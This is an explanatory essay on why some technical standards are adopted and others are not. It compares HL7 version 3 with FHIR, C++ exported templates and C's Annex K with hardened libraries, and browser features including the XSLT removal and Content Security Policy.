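In August 2011, Grahame Grieve, a software consultant who co-chaired HL7's methodology group, published *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* on the blog of his company, Health Intersections. He granted that version 3 worked quite well for organisations that adopted all of it and invested enough. But HL7 had meant it as a general standard for many different implementers, most of whom would use it because somebody else had chosen it.

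Grieve blamed HL7's design process. Changes were so hard to make that committees had to model everything in advance, and the resulting models were too large to implement without a big programme and expert help. HL7 had kept version 3 independent of any particular technology, which left more work for each implementer. It had also tried to satisfy too many kinds of implementer and satisfied none. In his view, HL7 was imposing consistency on a field whose inconsistencies it mostly hadn't created.

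The next day he argued the opposite in *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). Version 3 had shown that systems could exchange detailed clinical data based on a shared model, and large programmes were using it with real patients. It had also produced CDA and an enormous collection of requirements from clinical practice.

Other defenders, whose replies Grieve summarised in *v3 has failed?* (2011), pointed to the national programmes, to record systems built on the RIM and to SPL, a format for drug labelling. Some wanted HL7 to invest in better software tools, but Grieve doubted that tools would solve the underlying problem. He judged that his first post had narrowly won the argument, and said that nobody had really disputed its central claim that version 3 could not carry HL7 forward. Both sides accepted that a well-funded programme could make version 3 work, and they disagreed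 largely about what counts as failure.

### How FHIR reduced the work

Grieve already had a replacement called Resources for Health, which HL7 later renamed Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, or FHIR. In his *Letter to RFH Readers* (2011), which accompanied the first draft, he explained that he had started from the specification of Highrise, a commercial web product that people had recommended to him as simple and easy to implement. He then built a standard that could handle laboratory reports.

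A *resource* is a small record of one kind of thing, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result. Programs read, create and update resources with HTTP, the web's protocol. HL7's *HTTP Details* (2011), part of the first draft, specified the same set of operations for every type of resource, so a programmer who has learned to fetch a patient record can also fetch a test result. Grieve's proposal, *Resources For Health* (2011), moved the RIM's complexity out of the messages and into the definitions behind them, so most implementers would not have to deal with it.

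Like LDAP, FHIR kept much of its predecessor's content and changed how programmers accessed it. Ringholm, Spronk's consultancy, says in a history of the project that the resources would have been much harder to develop without version 3's models, and that FHIR reused much of the earlier work on data types and vocabularies. FHIR therefore appeared to take less work partly because others had already done some 15 years of analysis.

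To keep resources small, HL7 also adopted a rule that the core of a resource should contain only what most systems already use, a threshold often quoted as 80%. Anything else goes into an *extension*, a labelled addition with its own published definition. A clinic can use one to record in Eve's result whether a nurse took her blood at home, without changing the standard. Software that does not recognise an extension can normally ignore it, unless the sender has marked it as changing the meaning of the data. In version 3, by contrast, a new element could stop two systems from interpreting each other's data. Countries and industry groups write their own FHIR profiles, which can make particular elements mandatory.

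Starting in 2012, HL7 held public test events, called connectathons, where programmers tried to make their software work together using the current draft. They could report ambiguities while the drafters were still able to fix them.

HL7's members welcomed the proposal. In *RFH (Resources for Health)* (2011), however, Spronk said his main concern was governance, because people would have to agree where one resource ended and the next began, which would be hard for clinical data.

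### The glucose result in FHIR

FHIR represents a laboratory result with a resource called Observation. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, the American profile, contains a glucose example for another invented patient. Arranged in the same way, Eve's result looks like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Resource type | Observation |
| Status | Final |
| Category | Laboratory |
| Code | 1554-5, from LOINC |
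| Subject | Link to Eve Everywoman's Patient resource |
| Effective date and time | 15 February 2002, 07:30 |
| Value | 182 mg/dL |
| Interpretation | High |
| Reference range | 70 to 105 mg/dL |

A programmer can read this without knowing what an Act or an Entity is, and the test code is still tied to its catalogue. The example is short partly because it links to Eve's Patient resource, which a program must also fetch if it needs her name or date of birth.

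### From voluntary standard to legal requirement

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which required records software to make data available "without special effort" through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. In 2020 the health department's technology office, now known as ASTP, turned this into detailed rules that specified FHIR Release 4, the US Core profile and a minimum set of data, such as medications and laboratory results, that the API must provide. Authorised bodies test and certify the software. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals less if they do not use certified products.

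ASTP's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing between EHRs and Third-Party Technology* (2026) explains that, since 1 January 2023, users of certified software have had to make FHIR APIs available to patients and authorised business partners. The American health rules thus require a working connection that other people can ask to use, whereas GOSIP only required federal agencies to buy OSI products, which they could leave unused.

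Much of the implementation came before the mandate. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* that 84% of hospitals had FHIR-based APIs in 2019 and 93% had them in 2024. Software companies had known since 2016 that some requirement for APIs was coming, so adoption by 2019 was not purely voluntary. But McKenzie had noticed by about 2015 that programmers were finding FHIR on the web and trying it without any instruction, which he said had never happened with version 3.

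The 93% comes from the certified products that hospitals report having, so it measures what their software can do. ASTP's 2024 survey asked hospitals how they actually exchange data, and the shares are lower:

| Task | Standards-based API, such as FHIR | Other methods only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give patients access through apps | 71% | 16% |
| Accept data that patients submit | 48% | 16% |
| Bring in data for clinical decision support | 35% | 40% |
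| Bring in data from remote monitoring | 32% | 48% |
| Bring in data for insurers' prior approval of treatment | 24% | 52% |
| Provide data for quality reporting | 21% | 55% |

The rules directly cover patient access, which has the highest share. They do not cover data that patients submit, yet almost half of hospitals used a standards-based API for this too. The mandate may have helped indirectly, since a hospital that has installed FHIR for one task can reuse it for another. For the remaining tasks, most hospitals that exchanged data used only other methods. About half of the hospitals contacted responded to the survey.

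Adoption also depended on the supplier. Among hospitals using one of the three leading records systems, 74% gave patients access through a standards-based API, compared with 48% of other hospitals. The Federation of American Hospitals (2025) told regulators that patient-facing FHIR APIs were not fully deployed and that apps for doctors and nurses faced even greater difficulties. It also complained about the administrative work of connecting outside apps.

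Even when data arrives electronically, it may be of little use to the doctor. Patel and colleagues report that only 13% of family physicians surveyed in 2024 said outside information about medications often arrived automatically, was easy to find and was easy to reconcile with their own records. In 2025, 73% of hospitals still sent some patient information by mail or fax.

### Other reasons for FHIR's success

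FHIR had several advantages besides its smaller core. HL7 charged for most of its standards until 2013, but FHIR was free from the start. By 2011 many programmers already knew how to use web APIs, and smartphones had created a market for health apps. These conditions would have helped a larger standard too.

The comparison between FHIR and version 3 is still better evidence about complexity than OSI's defeat by TCP/IP. The same organisation wrote both health standards, for much the same users, and reused much of the content. It mainly changed how much work an implementer had to do before exchanging a first result. Lower complexity therefore probably caused much of FHIR's early uptake, but it is less likely to explain the last few percentage points, which came after the rules.

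### Growth, divergence and the survival of version 2

A reader asked Grieve, in *#FHIR, complexity, and modeling* (2014), whether FHIR was just another way to divide up the same complicated subject. FHIR has since grown to about 150 types of resource, and the minimum data set in the US rules has expanded from 52 elements in its first version to 129 in its sixth. The third version, with 94 elements, became compulsory on 1 January 2026. As with LDAP, most of this growth came after people were already using the simpler version. HL7 has published Release 5 and begun balloting Release 6, but the American API requirement is still based on Release 4. Naming a release in the requirement keeps everybody on the same version but slows the move to a better one.

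National profiles can undo some of the compatibility that FHIR provides. FHIR specifies where the code for a test goes, but people still have to agree on which code to use. The glucose example in PH Core, the Philippine profile, uses LOINC code 1558-6, for fasting glucose, while Eve's result has code 1554-5, for glucose after a 12-hour fast. A laboratory could justify either code for her test, but a program searching for one would miss results recorded under the other.

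In *FHIR vs openEHR*, a discussion on the forum of a rival approach to health records, one critic thinks FHIR repeats the faults of version 3 and CDA. He says HL7 keeps defining its own data structures for exchange, which creates endless work for systems that already have a clinical model. As evidence, another participant suggests searching a public registry of FHIR profiles for something as simple as blood pressure. The objection is strongest for systems built around a detailed clinical model and matters less for an app that only displays a result.

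Version 2 still carries much of the traffic inside hospitals. ASTP's survey has no separate figure for it, because the survey groups "HL7 interfaces", which usually means version 2, with proprietary APIs. HL7 is still developing the standard under the name Version 2+. A hospital whose laboratory results already reach the wards has little reason to replace the connection, because it would pay for programming and testing only to receive the same results.

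## C and C++: a required feature and an optional safety library that compilers left out

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a computer can run. C and C++ each have a single ISO standard that sets out what a compiler must accept, so compiler makers had no rival standard to switch to, but they still left out parts of both. Only one team built exported templates, a mandatory feature of C++98, the first C++ standard. Few suppliers offered Annex K, an optional set of safer functions added to the C standard in 2011. Other safety measures later reached hundreds of millions of lines of code, largely without programmers rewriting anything.

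### Exported templates

A template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code for particular types of data. With one sorting template, a programmer can sort numbers, names or invoices, and the compiler produces a separate version for each. The compiler needs the template's full source code to do this, so the author has to put that code in a file that every user's program includes. But a company can compile an ordinary function in advance and sell it without the source. If the company later changes the function, customers only have to link their programs to the new version, which is much quicker than recompiling them.

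The C++ committee wanted templates to have the same convenience, so it let an author mark a template with the word `export` and keep its body in a separate file. Many programmers expected this to hide their source code and speed up the building of large programs. Sutter and Plum (2003) explained in *Why We Can’t Afford Export* that it would generally do neither. A sorting template, for example, can't be compiled in advance for a type of invoice that a customer defines later. The compiler still needs the template's source or an equivalent, and it must regenerate every version when the template changes.

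Export was also very hard to implement. To compile a sorting template, for example, the compiler must look for a suitable comparison function both where the author defined the template and where the customer uses it. Normally both places are in the code it is already compiling. With export they are in separately compiled files, so the compiler has to keep track of the names in both, and in more files if the template uses other exported templates. It also has to check that the files don't define the same thing in conflicting ways, a check compilers could previously skip.

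Only Edison Design Group (EDG), a team of three whose code other companies license for their own compilers, implemented export. They spent a year and a half on the design and three person-years on the programming. They had implemented the whole Java language in two person-years. One of them worked for more than six months just on the check for conflicting definitions. The project took up three release cycles, and EDG missed promised dates for the first time in its history. When other compiler makers asked how best to implement export, EDG advised them not to.

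In 1996, before the standard came out, compiler makers unanimously opposed export because nobody had ever built it. They liked the idea of compiling templates separately but wanted to work out a design for the next edition. A straw vote that March went two to one against separate compilation. But in July the committee voted two to one for export, because most members thought it would be embarrassing to publish a standard without separate compilation for templates when C already had it for functions.

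EDG finished implementing export in 2002. It did so to conform to the standard, and no customers had asked for the feature. Comeau, a small compiler company, sold a product that included export, while Intel used EDG's code but shipped its compiler with export disabled. Sutter, who worked at Microsoft, and Plum argued that if other vendors implemented export, C++ would lose one to two years of progress on features that people wanted. If they continued to leave it out, the standard would lose credibility. Deprecating export would not solve this, they argued, because a deprecated feature remains in the standard and the committee would still have to design new template features around it. They considered the strongest objection to removing export to be the effort that some companies, including Plum's, had already put into it.

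The committee kept export for another seven years. In 2009 the British standards body called exported templates "a great idea that is generally understood to have failed", according to WG21's *Deprecation of export* (2009), an entry in the committee's issues list. The British body suggested deprecating the feature, but WG21 removed it altogether in March 2010, and C++11 came out without it.

EDG's figures show how much work one line in a list of mandatory features can create. They are weaker evidence that complexity alone kept compiler makers from adopting export, because the feature also did very little. John Spicer of EDG said that programmers could trivially rearrange any program that used export so that it no longer needed it. Compiler makers had accepted a lot of complexity elsewhere. The description of templates in the standard C++ reference books grew from 10 pages in 1990 to 44 about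 a decade later, and vendors implemented those templates because programmers used them.

### Annex K and its safer functions

Annex K addressed an undisputed need. Many attacks on C programs exploit *buffer overflows*, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. The ordinary function for copying text, `strcpy`, makes this easy because a call such as `strcpy(name, input)` specifies where the text should go but not how much room there is. If `name` has room for eight bytes and a user types "Montgomery", the function writes eleven bytes (ten letters and a closing zero), and the last three go into memory that may belong to something else.

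With Annex K, the programmer writes `strcpy_s(name, 8, input)`. If the text does not fit, `strcpy_s` leaves `name` empty and calls a *handler*, a function that the program can choose in advance. The handler may stop the program. If it doesn't, `strcpy_s` returns an error code, and the programmer has to write code to deal with it.

Microsoft developed these functions and proposed them to the C committee in 2003. ISO published them as a technical report in 2007, and the committee added them to the C standard as Annex K in 2011. *Field Experience With Annex K* (O'Donell and Sebor, 2015) examines the results. Both were engineers at the software company Red Hat. Sebor had helped introduce the functions at the network equipment maker Cisco, and the paper draws on experience with a code base of 50 million lines. O'Donell was not a neutral observer, because he led Red Hat's team for the GNU C Library,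 the usual C library on Linux, whose developers had repeatedly refused to add the annex.

They found four implementations:

| Implementation | What O'Donell and Sebor found in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Visual Studio | Incomplete and incompatible with the standard |
| Open Watcom | Nearly conforming, at least on paper |
| Safe C Library | Efficient, but limited to text and memory functions |
| Slibc | Complete, but too slow for production use |

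No popular Linux or BSD distribution offered any of them. Microsoft's version differed from the standard because the committee changed the design after Microsoft had started shipping it. For example, Microsoft's function for choosing a handler has a different name and takes a different kind of handler. A participant in *[RFC] Bounds-checking interfaces for LLVM libc*, a discussion among developers of another C library, says Microsoft could not adopt the late changes without breaking compatibility with its existing product. Code that followed the standard exactly therefore might not work with the most widely available implementation.

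### Errors introduced during conversion

The annex's designers had expected programmers to convert existing code with small local edits. O'Donell and Sebor found that the edits were larger and introduced new errors. One common mistake was to pass the size of the text being copied instead of the size of the buffer. In the example above, `strcpy_s` would then copy all of "Montgomery" into `name` and write past its end, just as `strcpy` does.

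Another mistake arose because `strncpy_s`, unlike `strncpy`, does not fill the unused part of a buffer with zeros. Some programmers who replaced `strncpy` with `strncpy_s` in networking code ended up sending the client whatever data was left in the buffer.

Error handling caused further trouble because many programmers ignored the returned error code. *Bounds-checking Interfaces* (Seacord, 2019), a defence of the annex, gives an example. A program builds a file path from the name of a safe folder, a subfolder chosen by the user and a file name. An attacker enters an extremely long subfolder name, and the function that should append it fails and empties the whole path. If the handler lets the program continue and the program doesn't check for the error, it appends the attacker's file name to the empty path and opens a file outside the safe folder.

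Programmers who did write error-handling code could seldom test it, because triggering the error required a bug that made text overflow its buffer, which they would fix as soon as they found it. O'Donell and Sebor concluded that the functions had led to "worse quality, less secure software" than established methods, and proposed removing Annex K from the standard.

### The case for keeping it

Seacord replied that O'Donell and Sebor had listed kinds of mistakes without counting them, and had examined only a few of the annex's functions before recommending that the committee remove them all. He pointed out that source-code analysis tools can detect a wrong buffer size. Microsoft used such tools, banned the old functions and modified its compiler to convert calls where it could work out the buffer size. Microsoft reported fewer defects in Office as a result.

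Whether conversion is worthwhile depends heavily on the missing counts. Suppose a company converts 10,000 calls, one in 500 of which contains an overflow, and its engineers introduce a new defect in one of every 200 conversions. They would remove 20 flaws and add 50. With one new defect per 2,000 conversions, they would add only five, and the project would look worthwhile. The new defects might also be less dangerous than the old ones. O'Donell and Sebor supplied no such rates, and Seacord also gave no figures when he reported Microsoft's success.

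He also argued that the annex best suited new code and that nobody had meant it as a reason to rewrite large amounts of working software. This is sensible advice, but it narrows the original aim, since Seacord himself lists easy use with existing code among the design goals. He acknowledged that, in Microsoft's experience, programmers easily misuse the functions without analysis tools. The annex thus worked best for a company that could build its own tools and require all its programmers to follow one policy.

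In 2018 the C committee was evenly divided over whether to repair Annex K or remove it. It kept the annex as an optional part of C23, the next edition of the standard. In the LLVM discussion, the proposal's supporters have offered a first piece of code, and a contributor from the chip designer Arm says some of Arm's users need the text functions. One participant argues that a library must implement whatever the standard contains. Another replies that the annex is optional and that the goal is the most useful library, which may not be the one that implements the most of the standard.

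### Protection that leaves the source code alone

O'Donell and Sebor preferred tools that add checks to existing programs. One of these is `_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, a feature of the GNU compilers and C library. A programmer still writes `strcpy(name, input)`, and the compiler adds a check to the call if it can determine that `name` has eight bytes. If the buffer comes from elsewhere and its size is unknown, the call stays unprotected. O'Donell and Sebor put the tool's effectiveness below 40% in a code base of millions of lines, but didn't explain how they measured it. Annex K can cover more cases because the programmer supplies the size, but it protects only calls that someone has correctly converted to its functions.

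Hardened C++ libraries apply the same idea to the standard containers that hold a program's data. If a program tries to read the fifteenth item in a ten-item list, an ordinary C++ library may read whatever is in memory at that point. A hardened library first checks the position against the list's length and normally stops the program if the position is out of range. Whoever builds the program turns on these checks with a compiler setting, so programmers don't have to change their code.

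Google turned on such a library in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later made it the default for its production servers. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), the checks reduced performance by 0.30% on average and uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old. Google expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. Crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30% after engineers fixed the bugs they had found. Google was evaluating its own project, and it compared crash rates before and after the fixes without a control group.

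The overhead is low partly because compilers can often remove a check when an earlier one already covers it. By contrast, compiler makers never built the optimised versions of Annex K that its designers had hoped for. Seacord reported that the annex's function for copying memory ran from 2% faster to 89% slower than the ordinary one, depending on the compiler. His figures are for a single function, so they are not directly comparable with Google's, which are for whole services.

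Google's engineers first used the hardened library in tests, where they found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and then extended it to production over several months while watching for crashes. A few components remained exempt. Programmers could bypass the checks in some places where speed was critical, but only after a safety review. The hardening also doesn't prevent other kinds of memory error, such as using memory the program has already released.

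### Hardening in C++26

All three major C++ standard libraries had some form of hardening, each with different checks and settings, before anyone proposed adding it to the standard. Varlamov and Dionne (2025), in *Standard library hardening*, based their proposal on experience with libc++, which Google uses. They selected a small number of checks that add little overhead because, in their experience, a few widely used checks are far more valuable than a long list that few people switch on. They postponed checks for several other parts of the library where they had too little experience.

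The committee accepted the proposal for C++26, but the first version allowed a program to report a failed check and then carry on with the invalid operation, much as an Annex K handler can let a program continue after an error. The committee fixed this in November 2025 (Sutter, 2025, *Trip report*). A failed check must now end the program, according to the programming site C++ Stories.

C++26 has taken longer than planned. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the committee completed its technical work in March 2026, reopened it, and completed it again that November, with a second approval ballot to follow. Most of the international comments concerned contracts, the new language feature that hardening uses to report failed checks. Varlamov and Dionne had written that hardening could easily do without contracts if the committee dropped them.

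### Who does the work

| | Exported templates | Annex K | Hardened C++ libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for suppliers | Years of changes to the compiler | A new set of functions | Simple checks in existing functions |
| Work for programmers | Reorganise source files | Change each call and handle its errors | Fix the bugs that the checks reveal |
| How to turn it on | Mark each template | Call the new functions | Change a compiler setting |
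| Experience before standardisation | None | Microsoft's version, which the committee then changed | Versions in all three major libraries |

Prior experience helped implementation, but Annex K also had some, because Microsoft had used its functions on a large scale before the C committee adopted them. That experience was of limited use to other suppliers because the committee changed the design and most companies lacked Microsoft's tools.

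How the work is divided seems to explain more. With Annex K, every programmer has to get every call right, and website operators have a similar problem with security policies they must write themselves. With a hardened library, a few specialists write each check once, and it protects every program built with hardening turned on. Hardening also changes the implementer's decision described earlier, because a company that turns it on benefits even if nobody else does. Annex K's functions would also have protected their first users, but most suppliers did not provide them.

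Hardening spread at Google before C++26, so the standard did not cause it. C++26 makes the same checks available across different libraries, but lets each supplier decide whether to offer a hardened version and how to turn it on. A company that never changes its compiler settings will get the protection only if its supplier makes hardening the default.

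## Web browsers and Content Security Policy

A web browser has to implement dozens of technical standards, which cover everything from the structure of a page to the vibration motor in a phone. The teams behind Google's Chromium, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko do most of this work. These are the three major browser engines, the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees. Website operators ignore many of the features these teams build. Content Security Policy (CSP), a standard for limiting which scripts can run on a page, is more widely used than those features, but most operators who use it to limit scripts choose settings that remove much of the protection.

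### How many features websites use

*Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* (Snyder, Ansari and colleagues, 2016) measured which browser features the 10,000 most popular websites used. It defined a feature as a function or property that a page can reach through JavaScript, the web's programming language. The researchers extracted 1,392 features from the 757 files that describe them in Firefox's source code. Most belonged to one of 74 standards.

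To record the use of browser features, the researchers wrote a browser extension that inserted code into every page before the page's own code could run. The inserted code replaced the browser's functions, such as the one that makes a phone vibrate, with versions that counted each call and passed it on to the original, so the page worked as usual. The extension could count changes to properties only on objects that exist once per page, such as the browser window.

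An automated visitor then clicked, scrolled and typed at random for 30 seconds on each of 13 pages per site. It did this five times in an ordinary browser and five times with software that blocks advertising and tracking. The researchers obtained data from 9,733 sites. In the ordinary browser, the features divided as follows:

| Use among the sites | Features | Share of all features |
|---|---:|---:|
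| Never | 689 | 49.5% |
| On fewer than 1% of sites | 416 | 29.9% |
| On 1% of sites or more | 287 | 20.6% |

How recently Firefox had added a feature did not explain how many sites used it. More than 80% of sites used one function for finding elements on a page, but only one site used the vibration function, which Firefox had offered for longer.

The automated visitor seems to have missed little on the pages it could reach. It found no new standards in its fifth round, and when the researchers browsed 92 of the sites by hand, they triggered nothing new on 83.7% of them. But it never logged in, so the true share of unused features was probably lower. It found WebRTC, the standard behind video calls in the browser, on only 30 sites, and people often have to log in before they can join a call.

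These figures are ten years old, but more recent data also vary widely between features. *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, reports that 23.6% of mobile pages used Subresource Integrity, which checks that nobody has altered a script from another site. Only 3.7% of sites sent a Permissions Policy, which can turn off features like the camera. Sites have to add both protections deliberately, so they are not representative of all browser features.

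Even features that hardly any site uses add security risks. Snyder and colleagues reviewed three years of reported security flaws in Firefox and linked 111 of them to individual web standards. Ten were in Web Audio, which fewer than 2% of the sites they studied used, and eight were in WebRTC. Only four were in the core standard for changing a page's content, which over 90% of the sites used. Anyone who opened a malicious page in Firefox was exposed to the Web Audio flaws, even if none of the sites they usually visited used Web Audio.

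### Why browser makers implement so much

When a page doesn't work, the user will probably blame the browser, and can install another one for free. Snyder and colleagues add that the web competes with apps written for a particular phone or computer, so browser makers want web pages to have the same abilities. Browser makers also tend to maintain one body of code for all devices, so even a desktop browser can support vibration.

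Browser makers can also afford the work. Apple, Google and Microsoft are among the richest companies in the world, and a team only has to build a feature once for it to reach every user of its browser. There are only three major engines, so each team can also find out fairly easily what the others plan. That helps counter the vicious circle Pemberton saw, in which no browser maker implemented a feature because nobody demanded it.

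Since 2021 browser makers have coordinated through a yearly programme, now called Interop. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the software consultancy Igalia choose features that should work the same way in every browser, and shared tests measure each browser's progress. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes the browser makers racing towards scores above 95% by the end of 2025.

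Those scores cover only listed features, and a feature needs good tests to be listed. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) explains that when an important proposal lacks suitable tests, the group investigates what is missing. Accessibility, which includes support for blind users' screen readers, was under investigation in 2025 and still is in 2026. Some features from the 2025 list are also on the 2026 list because fixes to their tests and specifications came too late to count in 2025. The programme thus does roughly for browsers what connectathons did for FHIR, though only for features that can be tested automatically.

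### Removing XSLT

Browser makers rarely remove a feature, because some website probably depends on it. They are now trying to remove XSLT, a language for converting XML data into other forms, usually readable web pages. For example, a router can send its settings as XML, and the browser can use an XSLT stylesheet to display them.

The W3C published XSLT in 1999, and the major browsers adopted it within a few years. It published more powerful versions in 2007 and 2017, but no major browser engine implemented either one. By then most web developers were using JavaScript for the same job.

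Google wants to remove XSLT from Chrome because the code that processes it is old, complex and written in C and C++, which makes it prone to buffer overflows, according to Freed and Röttsches (2025) in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*. The code also gets less maintenance than the rest of the browser because so few sites use XSLT. They estimate that about 0.02% of page loads use it. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a notice from the same month, gives an average of about 0.05% for XSLT's JavaScript interface alone. The two figures conflict, since the total should include use of the interface, but both are very small.

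Low usage had not been enough to get XSLT removed before. In April 2013, a developer who had worked on XSLT for Apple's browser wrote in *Standardizing on libxslt for XSLT support* that hardly any sites seemed to use it, but that removing it was probably impossible for now. A later Chromium notice proposed removing XSLT and put the affected share below 0.02%, but the feature stayed. *Google is killing the open web* (wok.oblomov.eu), written by an opponent of the removal, dates Google's first proposal to 2013 and describes it as very unpopular.

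This time Google has set a long timetable. Chrome began warning developers in October 2025 and deprecated XSLT that December. XSLT is due to stop working for most users on 17 November 2026, but websites and companies that need more time can get an exemption until August 2027. WebKit and Gecko also plan to remove it. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025), a reply to critics, describes how a browser maker can find out who depends on a feature by turning it off for 1% of downloads, investigating any complaints, and gradually raising the share over several releases if there are none.

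Some remaining XSLT users will have a lot of work to do. Nintex's *Chromium XSLT deprecation* tells customers of its business software to install a fix before November or keep XSLT temporarily through a company-wide setting. In *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, myx (2026) asked WebKit's developers to keep XSLT for a company whose telecoms equipment cannot be upgraded, but they closed the request as invalid. In the Chromium discussion of the same request, Freed suggested a browser extension that does the conversion, pointed out that an old version of the browser would still support XSLT, and offered to help with the migration. The extension could work, but staying on an old browser means giving up later security fixes.

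The share of page loads that use a feature is a poor guide to how much removing it hurts. A million people who each open one XSLT page by accident produce as many page loads as a thousand technicians who each open a thousand for work, but the million would hardly notice the change. Snyder and colleagues' survey would have missed the technicians' pages, because a crawl of popular public websites doesn't reach equipment on a company's internal network.

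### What a security policy contains

CSP dates from 2010 and addresses *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a script into somebody else's page. Suppose an online shop displays customers' reviews without checking them properly. An attacker posts a review containing a script, and every reader's browser runs the script as if the shop had written it. The script can read what a customer types or place orders in the customer's name.

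The shop can reduce the danger by sending a policy with each page:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' scripts.example;
  frame-ancestors 'none';
  upgrade-insecure-requests
```

The first line names the header, the part of the server's reply that carries the policy. The other lines are called directives:

- `default-src 'self'` lets the page load images, fonts and other content only from the shop's own address, unless another directive sets a different rule.
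- `script-src 'self' scripts.example` sets such a rule for scripts. They can come from the shop or from one outside supplier.
- `frame-ancestors 'none'` stops other sites from displaying the page inside their own, a trick for getting people to click on something they cannot see.
- `upgrade-insecure-requests` makes the browser use an encrypted connection for everything on the page.

The attacker's script is *inline*, meaning that its code is in the page itself. The policy allows only scripts in separate files from the two permitted addresses, so the browser blocks it. The browser also blocks the shop's own inline scripts, perhaps including the one that opens the menu. The shop can fix this by moving each of its scripts into a separate file or by adding `'unsafe-inline'` to the script rule, but the second option also allows the attacker's script to run.

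*Injecting CSP for Fun and Security*, a paper from the mid-2010s, found that all major browsers supported CSP but only 20 of the 1,000 most popular sites used it. Of those 20 sites, 18 used `'unsafe-inline'`.

### Policies that gave no protection

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google researchers used a search engine's collection of about 100 billion pages to study CSP on 1,680,867 hosts (roughly, separate web addresses). Using automatic checks, they found that an attacker able to insert a script into a page could easily get around 94.72% of the distinct policies.

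The 94.72% figure is a share of distinct policies, each counted once however many sites used it, and not a share of websites. It also doesn't mean that the sites using those policies were open to attack, since CSP is a second line of defence and matters only if a site has a flaw that lets a script in. But a policy that fails when a site has such a flaw doesn't protect against cross-site scripting.

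Policies failed because of their lists of permitted addresses as well as `'unsafe-inline'`. *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, a 2017 HITB conference talk, reported that these lists caused 75.81% of all policies to fail. The shop in the example trusts everything at `scripts.example`. If the supplier keeps thousands of files there for many customers, an attacker may find one that can be made to run other code. The shop's operator would have to know all of those files to judge whether the list is safe.

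Lists also go out of date. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) used the Internet Archive to trace how 10,000 highly ranked sites had changed their policies over the years. They found that sites had long struggled to restrict content with CSP. Some policies looked secure but listed misspelt addresses or addresses whose registration had expired, which let an attacker bypass them. Anyone can register such an address and put scripts there, so a policy can become unsafe when a registration expires, even if the site has not changed.

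### The simpler policy

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed doing without address lists. The server instead creates a *nonce*, a random value that it uses for one page load only. It puts the nonce in the policy and in each script tag that the site's own programmers wrote. De Ryck, in *Demystifying CSP for modern applications*, gives an example:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-x4GACP2dm0UCK'

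<script nonce="x4GACP2dm0UCK">
```

The browser runs the script because the two values match. The attacker wrote the malicious review before the server created this page, so they could not have known the nonce. Their script has no matching value, and the browser blocks it.

Modern pages often load one script that then loads several others, from addresses the site's operator may not know. The researchers therefore added a keyword, `'strict-dynamic'`, which lets an approved script load further scripts. A policy with a nonce and this keyword fits on one line and doesn't require a list of script suppliers. According to the HITB talk, the keyword made CSP "radically easier to deploy".

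### Adoption ten years later

CSP itself has spread. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, requested the home pages of the million most popular sites, of which 819,002 responded. He found a policy on 170,057 of them, compared with 1,365 in 2015. Helme runs a company that collects reports about CSP violations, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Web Almanac's figures for overall adoption are close to his:

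| | Web Almanac, 2025 | Helme, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sites with a CSP | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| The shares below are of | policies with script rules | all policies |
| `'unsafe-inline'` | 92% | 46.8% |
| `'unsafe-eval'` (lets scripts run text as code) | 77% | 41.9% |
| Nonce | about 20% | 24.7% |
| `'strict-dynamic'` | about 10% | 1.6% |

The rates for `'unsafe-inline'` differ so much largely because many policies have no rule for scripts. Five of the most common policies listed in the Almanac contain only directives about encrypted connections and framing, and together they account for about 54% of all CSP headers on mobile pages. Their operators use CSP for something other than its original purpose. The samples must also differ, because Helme's share of policies with a nonce is higher, even though counting all policies should lower it.

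Browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` if the policy also contains a nonce or a hash (a fingerprint of a particular script), so a careful operator can keep it for very old browsers without weakening the policy in newer ones. But nonces are too rare to explain most of the 92%. Even if every policy with a nonce also contained `'unsafe-inline'`, about 72% of the policies with script rules would have it without a nonce. Some of these may use hashes, which the Almanac's figures do not cover, and the rest allow any inline script.

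Helme's crawl may understate effective use of CSP because he looked only at home pages, and some sites protect just their payment or account pages. But only 2,774 sites in his sample had `'strict-dynamic'`, so it seems unlikely that strict policies are widespread on the pages he missed.

Simplification thus did less for CSP than it did for X.500 or health records. LDAP and FHIR mostly removed work that every implementer would otherwise have had to do. A strict CSP removes the address list, but somebody still has to go through the site's pages and mark every legitimate script. On an old site this could mean thousands of pages, some written by programmers who left long ago. The server must also put a fresh nonce into every copy of a page, which is awkward for sites that store finished pages and send the same copy to everyone. The operator sees no benefit until the policy blocks an attack, while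 a script that somebody forgot to mark stops working immediately.

Adoption of other CSP directives gives some idea of how much this work matters. `upgrade-insecure-requests` and `frame-ancestors` each appear in about half of all CSP headers, according to the Web Almanac. Both belong to the same standard as nonces and work in the same browsers, but an operator can add them without changing any scripts. The comparison is imperfect because the directives solve different problems, and some operators may worry more about encryption than injected scripts.

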